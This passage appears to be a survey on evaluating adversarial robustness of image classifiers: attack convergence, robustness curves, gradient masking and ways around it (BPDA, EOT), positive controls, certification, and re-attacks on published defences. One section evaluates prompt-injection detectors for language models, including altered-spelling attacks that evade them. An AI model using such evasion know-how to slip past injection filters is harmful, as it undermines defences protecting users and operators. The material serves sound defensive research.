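Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the success rate rises. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. A stable success rate shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving, since an attack with useless gradients also levels off, and does so immediately.

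Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so a limit on computation rarely makes sense in a white-box threat model. A query limit is more plausible for a black-box attacker, since a service can count requests.

When a black-box attack does badly against a defended model, the evaluator needs to know whether it ran out of queries or steps. *RobustBlack* (2024) tests this on an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50. It holds ε at 4/255, gives its two best black-box attacks four times their usual computation, and compares the results with those on an ordinary ResNet-50 at the usual level. If success on the robust network remains low, too little computation is a less likely explanation.

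### Robust accuracy as a curve

Attack success rates depend strongly on perturbation size. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), the success rate of one score-based attack rises from 27% at ε = 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. Model rankings can also change, as in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, where one model beats a PGD-trained network under white-box attack at ε = 0.05 but falls below it at 0.15. A robustness-perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε, so evaluators do not have to choose a single perturbation budget.

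Running a fixed-budget attack again at every ε is expensive. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as FAB does. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies the image. For n test images, the whole curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}[\,d(x)>\varepsilon\,].$$

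The attack may have missed a smaller perturbation, so each d(x) is an upper bound on the true distance, and the curve is an upper bound on the true curve.

Take two invented models and three images, with distances in colour levels.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Larger of the two | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

At a budget of 2.5 levels, A is robust on two of the three images and B on all three. At 5.5 levels, A is robust on one and B on none. The curves cross, so neither model is more robust at every budget.

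### The attack frontier and its three query tiers

Different attacks find different distances on the same image. The attack frontier is the curve that results from keeping the smallest distance found by any attack in a pool. It shows how far a particular attack falls short of the best known result. Write $A_a$ for the area under the curve from attack a, $A_*$ for the area under the frontier and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ for the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The Attack Optimality Index is

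$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-A_*}.$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area if no attack succeeded. The index is therefore the share of the achievable reduction in area that attack $a$ produces, and it equals 1 if the attack matches the frontier everywhere.

Running every attack in the pool on every model would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller combinations with a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty combination and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per added query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model, so white-box computation counts too. They save the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries to form the tiers. Each tier contains the previous one and continues its runs, so measured robustness cannot rise as the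 evaluator moves up.

They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table compares the 12,000-query tier with AutoAttack on these held-out models. Its last two columns use one standard ε for each norm and dataset. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, new tier | Models where new tier's AOI is at least as high | Models where its robust accuracy is at least as low | Mean change in robust accuracy |
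|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 97.14% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 99.23% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The new tier comes closer to the frontier than AutoAttack over whole curves, particularly under L2, where it matches or beats AutoAttack on 12 models even with 4,000 queries. Part of this advantage may come from the method of comparison. AutoAttack gives one point at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. At the standard L-infinity budget, the two methods nearly agree, with AutoAttack very slightly stronger. That agreement supports AutoAttack's scores for conventionally trained robust models, but not for defences that mask their gradients, because the new pool contains only white-box gradient attacks.

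The nested tiers also let an evaluator stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new model's curve further. The evaluator then knows that the new model can't beat the established one under the full 12,000-query test, and can skip the remaining 8,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues conclude that the new model is less robust at every budget, which goes slightly too far because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it.

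### The Defense Optimality Index

The defence frontier is the counterpart for models. For each image, it keeps the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves under the attack combination. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a model's curve by the area under this frontier. The area under a curve equals the average distance, so the index can also be written as a ratio of sums:

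$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(f)}{\mathrm{area}(\text{defence frontier})}=\frac{\sum_x d(x;f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x;g)},$$

where g runs over all the models in the pool. In the invented example, A and B both score 12/15, or 0.80. Their curves cross and their scores are equal, so someone who cares about small perturbations should look at the curves and choose B. The score also depends on the pool. A third model with a distance of 10 on the first image would raise the frontier's sum to 20 and lower both scores to 0.60, though neither model had changed. To keep scores comparable, Scionis and colleagues fix the reference pool and publish it.

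They argue for the index because single-budget rankings are unstable. When they ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets, the order changed on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places under L-infinity. The DOI gives one ranking per norm and dataset, and six of these eight rankings were identical at all three query tiers.

Even when scores are averaged over ε, rankings still depend on the choice of norm. One CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations ranks first of 20 under that norm, with a DOI of 87.7%, but 16th under L2, with 54.2%. A network trained against L1 perturbations ranks first under L1 and third under L2, but 16th under L-infinity. Someone who knows which perturbations to expect can use the ranking for that norm. Otherwise, the suite needs several perturbation types.

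### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Real attackers need not keep within any of these norms. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a suite of attacks that models had not been trained on, including four new ones. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to these attacks.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types include L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, colour changes, small shifts in pixel positions, elastic distortions and changes to JPEG-compressed images. The paper distinguishes a defender who knows every test attack in advance from one who knows some or none. None of the 16 models had trained on all of the attacks, so the benchmark mainly tests how well robustness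 carries over to attacks a model did not train on.

Raw accuracy would be unfair here because some attacks are harder than others. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under attack P by the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained specifically against P. The average and worst-case competitiveness ratios are

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{avg}}=100\times \underset{P}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{worst}}=100\times \min_P \frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},$$

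with acc* for the specialised network. The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score only 3.30. Even if the specialised network had been perfect, a score of 3.30 would mean an accuracy of at most 3.3% on the worst attack, against 10% for random guessing. The models with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest clean accuracies. The best of them classified 72.47% of unaltered images correctly, while the leader on the average score managed 88.87%.

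A separate stability constant measures how abruptly accuracy changes between a known attack and a similarly difficult one. It is the largest ratio, across pairs of attacks, of the difference in accuracy to the difference in difficulty, so it can be very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult. The constant is 1,901 for the model with the highest average score, 458 for the runner-up and 1.75 for a model with almost no known attacks. The last value is low partly because there were few pairs to compare, so the constant seems less useful than the plain accuracies.

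Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest, and no model averaged above 38.48 against elastic distortions. Larger networks often did worse than smaller ones, contrary to earlier findings for single norms. In one set of experiments, longer training raised the average score across attack types but lowered the worst-case score, so a suite should report both. The benchmark has no tier for black-box attacks, and Dai and colleagues note that its results may be inaccurate for models whose gradients are hidden.

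### Separating conditions for a language model

Evaluators can also separate test conditions for text, although text has no obvious counterpart to an ε-ball. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this for detectors of prompt injection, text meant to override the instructions an application has given to a language model. A detector checks each input before it reaches the model and blocks those it classifies as attacks. A detector that blocked every input would catch every attack, so errors on harmless inputs need a separate test.

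The benchmark has an ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts and separate sets for other conditions. The over-blocking set contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for example because they discuss computer security. Another set has 405 attacks with altered spelling or characters. A third has 2,000 prompts from specialised fields such as law and medicine, and a fourth has 1,998 prompts in unfamiliar formats. The table gives percentages. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked prompts that are attacks.

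| Detector | Ordinary, F1 | Attack-like but harmless, wrongly blocked | Altered attacks, caught | New fields, F1 | New formats, harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 96.6 | 40.9 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 79.2 |
| DistilBERT | 98.3 | 47.0 | 98.8 | 88.9 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.8 | 38.3 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 81.1 |
| ProtectAI | 90.4 | 21.6 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 45.3 |
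| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 53.9 | 15.2 | 32.4 | 19.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 56.9 | 18.0 | 48.4 | 79.2 | 22.2 |

Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors on the benchmark's own training data. The next two are existing injection detectors, and the last two screen for unsafe content more broadly. Each group uses its own decision rules, so scores can be compared only within a group.

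DeBERTa-v3 wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary set and 38.3% in the set that resembles attacks. The second set deliberately concentrates difficult cases, so its figure does not estimate errors on everyday traffic, but the ordinary score does not reveal the problem. Changing the detection threshold does not solve it, because no threshold gave any of the first three detectors an F1 of at least 95% while wrongly blocking at most 10% of the harmless prompts taken from public collections. The lowest average rate was 22.6%.

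A single score for shifted conditions would also combine two opposite failures, missing attacks and blocking harmless prompts. DistilBERT catches only 43.5% of attacks written in programming vocabulary. On legal text, it catches nearly all attacks but blocks about a quarter of harmless prompts, though that rate varied widely between training runs. The formatting results are harder to interpret because the harmless prompts in that set come from the over-blocking set, so the 81.1% for DeBERTa-v3 reflects both the new format and a weakness the model already had.

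The high scores on altered attacks come from tests against a weak attacker. Shire and Kim used kinds of alteration already in the training data, and their attacker receives no feedback and never adapts an attack to the detector. By the standards of an image suite, the benchmark covers several conditions thoroughly but has no query or adaptive tier.

### Whether AI agents can supply the adaptive tier

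An AI agent that could design adaptive attacks would greatly reduce the work this tier requires. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents built on language models could break published defences for image classifiers. It used 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that teachers of the subject had rewritten as exercises. An agent succeeded if it reduced robust accuracy to below half of clean accuracy.

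| Agent's model | Real research code | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 of 51 (about 21%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 or 9 of 51 | 18 of 24 (75%) |

The paper gives both counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code, in different places. On either count, the agent did far worse on real code than on the tidy teaching exercises, so its success rate on the exercises would badly overstate its usefulness to an evaluator. These results are for models from early 2025 and are poor evidence about newer ones.

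Agents may not be able to reach 100% on this benchmark, because some of the defences they fail to break may be robust. Even under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy, which would not count as a break.

An agent's successful attacks are still easy to use, because anyone can check that a perturbed image is within the budget and that the model misclassifies it. An evaluator can add such images to those from other attacks and lower the model's score. At the 2025 success rates, an agent's failure to break a defence was very weak evidence of robustness, and a human expert still had to supply the attacks for the adaptive tier.

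## Checking that the attacks are strong enough

Evaluators can check whether an attack is too weak by testing it on a model that is certain to contain an adversarial example, or by monitoring it for known faults as it runs. Neither check can rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. Ruling that out requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every change within the perturbation budget.

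### Gradient masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes two ways a defence can make gradient attacks fail. It can add real robustness by moving the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, further from the image. It can also use gradient masking, which leaves the boundary where it was but changes the direction of the gradient, so that the attack searches in the wrong place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term gradient obfuscation for masking that follows from the design of the defence, and describes three forms and a way around each.

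Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some operation in the model has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16, raising a red value from 115 to 116 has no effect, since both round to 112, so the gradient is zero. But an attack with a budget of 8 levels can raise the value to 121, which rounds to 128.

The way around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get a prediction, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Write g for the rounding step and f for the classifier. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing:

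$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The attack must still use the real operation to compute the prediction. When the 2018 study used the replacement for the prediction too, the attack became far less effective or stopped working.

Stochastic gradients come from random components, such as a random resizing of the image before each classification. Two runs on one image give different gradients, and either may point in a poor direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k random draws $t_1,\dots,t_k$ at every step of the attack:

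$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations, for example when a defence cleans the image in a loop before classifying it. Over 50 passes through the loop, halving the gradient each time leaves less than 10^-15 of it, while multiplying it by 1.5 each time makes it more than 600 million times larger. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the loop, g, leaves unchanged. This requires a differentiable function h with g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker searches over z, and the gradient no longer has to pass through g.

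Networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training. Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images, 88.5% under a single-step attack of the same size, and zero under PGD. Near an image, the loss of such a network climbs steeply and then drops, so one large step overshoots the peak. Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree, and a published defence called adversarial interpolation supports this. The defended network's accuracy at 8/255 was 73.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack, so its gradients were misleading but still partly useful.

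### A front end with no obvious fault

Rounding steps and random numbers are easy to spot in a defence's code. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong gradient masking without either. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. Every operation in the denoising network is differentiable, and a skip connection adds its input directly to its output, which normally helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained the denoising network adversarially but very lightly, with a learning rate of around one millionth and at most one pass through the data.

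The table gives percent accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with margins of error of a few percentage points for most entries. The random ensemble picks one of three models for each query.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Auto-PGD with another attack | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | not run | 1 | not run |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 75 (with FAB) | 1 | 0 |
| Random ensemble, all with front ends | 91 | 89 | 70 (with Square) | 74 | 3 |

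Fifty steps of PGD with five restarts lowered the single front-end model's accuracy by only three points. The front end barely changes the image, so Boytsov and colleagues ran BPDA using the gradient of the classifier alone, and accuracy fell to zero.

Square also broke the single model but did badly against the ensemble. Random selection alone explains most of that failure, since Square left an ensemble of three ordinary networks without front ends at 76% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 2%. A defence that combines masking with randomness can therefore withstand both gradient and black-box attacks and still be almost completely breakable.

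The most striking result came from an ensemble whose classifiers had undergone some adversarial training before Boytsov and colleagues added the front ends. Its accuracy was 90.8% under attacks from the AutoAttack package but 18.2% under adversarial examples transferred from the same classifiers without their front ends. The 90.8% figure is about 15 points above the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench. The leaderboard's rules exclude random models, but they don't apply to people who run AutoAttack themselves. The software prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues consider easy to miss, and suggests a version for random models. That version omits Square, the attack that revealed the single front-end model's weakness.

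AutoAttack can work well on random ensembles when the members don't mask their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues built three ensembles from adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual members under PGD.

The front-end models did show some warning signs. Their accuracy fell slowly as ε grew and stayed above zero even at ε = 1, which is in effect an unlimited budget. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists this among five signs of masking, each a violation of the order that attack results should follow, and notes that the list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers began to use the list as a sufficient test anyway. Popovic and colleagues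 studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that the five signs are not enough to determine whether masking is present.

### Planting an adversarial example

A positive control does not depend on knowing which kind of masking to look for. The one that Zimmermann and colleagues devised is called the binarization test, because it turns the original task into a choice between two classes. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

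1. Split the network into its final layer and everything before it, called the feature extractor. Keep the feature extractor unchanged, because it contains the behaviour that might defeat an attack.
2. Sample 999 random images from inside the ε-ball around the test image. Sample one more from a corner of the ball, where every colour value differs from the original by exactly ε.
3. Compute the features of all these images and train a new final layer on them. The original and the inner images are class 0, and the corner image is class 1. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
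4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since very large or small logits can themselves defeat a weak attack.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an image in class 1.
6. Try a comparable number of random images from the ball and record whether any of them is in class 1.

Write $f^*$ for the feature extractor, w and b for the new layer's weights and offset, $x_c$ for the test image and $x_b$ for the corner image. The modified classifier is

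$$h(x)=\mathbb{1}\big[w\cdot f^*(x)+b>0\big],\qquad h(x_c)=0,\quad h(x_b)=1,\quad \|x_b-x_c\|_\infty=\varepsilon .$$

The corner image is within the perturbation budget and has a different label, so an adversarial example must exist. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

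Random search shows how hard the test is. If random images often land in class 1, even a poor attack will pass. If the class 1 region is extremely small, an attack that would have worked on the real defence may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if random search does much worse at that setting, and fails if no setting gives it a near-perfect score.

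They varied the test's difficulty on one defence, for which three attacks had given robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the new decision boundary closer to the planted image, the two weaker attacks found adversarial examples less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. The test can therefore distinguish a good attack from a mediocre one if it is hard enough.

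One of the eleven failed evaluations, which scored 0.04, was for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some layers kept updating their internal statistics, so the model changed during the attack. They froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

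Defences that use a detector to reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The regular version plants an image that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything on the new task. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find a rejected image. One published attack that ignored the detector in such a defence scored 0.26 on the regular version and 0.63 on the inverted one.

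### What the binarization test misses

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. On images that the model already got wrong, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The test cannot detect this error because the modified classifier labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted and true labels always match. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

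An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also scored below 0.95, although they had already lowered robust accuracy drastically. Their low scores suggest that a better attack could lower it further. Evaluators need to adapt the test to models without an ordinary final layer, such as those that classify an image by its nearest neighbours. This may be impossible for classifiers built on generative models.

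Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack is strong enough. It shows that the attack can find one kind of planted target, a random corner of the ball, through this feature extractor, but the original network's adversarial examples may be harder to find.

### Monitoring the attack as it runs

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six symptoms of failure that can be checked in an attack without changing the model, and suggests a fix for each.

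| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns an image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
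| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute but not the target | Attack all parts of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

For the fourth indicator, suppose the attack lowers its loss from 2.0 to −1.0 over the whole run, and by 0.06 in the last ten steps. Those steps account for 0.06/3.0, or 2%, of the total decrease, so the attack has not finished. Pintor and colleagues found silent success even in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

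They applied the indicators to seven published defences, with 100 test images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After the fixes, no defence had robust accuracy above 9%, compared with 32% to 95% originally. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one served as controls, and neither triggered an indicator.

The last indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size against six well-known robust models, and it failed on at least two of ten images for every model. They concluded that the robustness evaluations of all six were unreliable. One of the six was an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues, on which the attack failed for three or four images, depending on the loss. But when Gomes ran ordinary PGD, also with no limit, against a network from Carmon's paper, accuracy fell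 to zero. The failures may reflect how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit, and they seem to be weak evidence that it misses adversarial examples within a limit of 8/255.

The binarization test works for any attack, including black-box ones, but it doesn't help find the cause of a failure. The indicators do, though they apply only to gradient attacks and to faults that someone has already described. It makes sense to run the binarization test first and then use the indicators to find out why an attack failed it. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might still succeed even when no indicator is triggered.

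*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training and two had adversarial training with different budgets. The two adversarially trained networks differed substantially in robust accuracy, but they had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. They did differ in the number of steps before the label changed. A smooth loss curve that levels off is therefore evidence that the attack has converged, but little evidence of how robust the model is. The study used one small architecture and no defences known to mask gradients, so it doesn't show whether such curves could reveal masking.

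### The same attack in different software

An evaluator may choose a good attack but get a poor implementation of it from a software library. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks. Its software wraps each target model in a layer that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack at its query limit. The layer also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, so an attack isn't penalized for returning a worse one.

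Each attack implementation's score is its optimality, the same ratio of areas as the Attack Optimality Index, averaged over the models. The attacks are ranked by this score, and new ones can be added without rerunning the old ones.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD was among the few attacks that did consistently well, but its performance depended on the software library. On CIFAR-10 its optimality was 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone who used the weaker version could report a much higher robust accuracy for the same model and honestly describe the attack as Auto-PGD. Other implementations crashed under certain conditions or mishandled labels.

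AttackBench measures an attack's optimality relative to the other attacks in its pool, which is a serious limit for defences with masked gradients. If every attack in the pool fails in the same way, the best result is also poor, and a bad attack can score highly. AttackBench is useful for choosing an implementation, but the chosen attack still needs a positive control on the particular defence.

### Formal verification

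The accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many checks the attack passes. Certified accuracy provides a lower bound. It is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label.

Formal verification derives the proof from the network's own arithmetic. The simplest method replaces each input number with the interval of values that the budget allows and carries the intervals through every layer. Take an invented network with two inputs, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, and a budget of 0.1 under L-infinity. The inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.2, 0.4]. Suppose the network computes two intermediate values,

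$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)\in[0.7,\,1.1],\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\in[0.1,\,0.5],$$

and that the correct class leads its only rival by $h_1-h_2$. The lead is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It is always positive, so the label can't change, and no attack was necessary to show this.

If the lead were instead $h_1-h_2-0.3$, the same calculation would give a lower bound of −0.1, and the proof would fail. The image would still be robust, because the lead simplifies to $2x_2-0.3$, which is never below 0.1. The interval method's bound is too low because it uses $x_1=0.5$ for the lowest value of $h_1$ and $x_1=0.7$ for the highest value of $h_2$, although a single image can't have both. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

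Exact methods avoid the error by splitting the problem into cases, depending on whether each "max" returns zero or its other argument. Thirty undecided units can produce about a billion cases, and large networks have far more units. Verifiers therefore combine loose bounds with limited splitting, and leave some images undecided.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's layers. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common prediction. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability that f predicts the top class under this noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation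 with an L2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time. The runner-up's probability is at most $1-p_A$. Substituting that value gives a simpler and slightly more cautious radius, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also uses:

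$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so the image would count towards certified accuracy if the prediction is correct. If $p_A$ were 0.8, the radius would be only 0.42, and the image would not count.

The formula works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old cloud and the new one overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the top class from the rest, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. A shift of length r then lowers the top class's probability from $p_A$ to

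$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the guaranteed minimum probability of the top class from 0.90 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where another class could be equally likely. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger L2 radius can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone.

Evaluators can't know $p_A$ exactly, so they estimate it by sampling and use a cautious lower limit. If f predicts the top class for 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, the one-sided 99.9% lower limit on $p_A$ is about 0.87, which reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only about 1.23. The certificate therefore holds at a chosen confidence level, unlike a proof from formal verification.

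More noise increases the radius for a given $p_A$, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several papers that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

The radius also applies only to L2. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount produces a perturbation with an L2 norm about 55 times that amount. An L2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees robustness to L-infinity perturbations of only up to about 3 colour levels per value, less than half the usual 8.

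### Using both bounds

For one model, one set of test images and one budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose an evaluator certifies that a model is robust on 550 of 1,000 test images, and 700 images survive every attack tried. True robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%. The other 150 surviving images are undecided, and either a better attack or a better proof could settle them. Gradient masking can inflate only the upper bound, because certification doesn't depend on a search for successful attacks.

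Both bounds must apply to the same classifier. A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier, so an attack on the base network without noise gives no upper bound for that classifier. The two bounds can also be checked against each other. If an attack finds an adversarial example inside a certified radius, the certificate or the attack code has an error, or the sampling produced one of the rare false certificates that its confidence level allows.

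Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences had not matched the robustness of adversarial training, and in 2024 Boytsov and colleagues still described certified defences as limited in applicability. A low certified accuracy may mean that the model is fragile or that the proof method is loose. Evaluators therefore still rely mainly on attacks to test most models on robustness leaderboards.

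## What happened when robustness claims were attacked again

The people who develop a defence are usually the first to evaluate it. In two large studies, other researchers attacked published defences again and found that 20 of 22 were weaker than reported.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed white-box robustness but offered no certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, and the study's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not lower their reported accuracy. The table gives some of the results as percent accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of at most 0.031.

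| Defence | Images | First reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding has no useful gradient. The developers designed a white-box attack to get around this, and it lowered accuracy to 80%. Examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%. Transferred examples should not beat a white-box attack, so the original paper contained evidence that its white-box attack was too weak.

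Under the new attack, the encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, while adversarial training alone keeps about 50%. The combined network had trained on examples from the developers' weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Evaluation then improved. Almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen newer defences they attacked, which they had chosen from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, but Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had selected. They also contacted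 the developers, who in all but one case acknowledged that the attacks worked.

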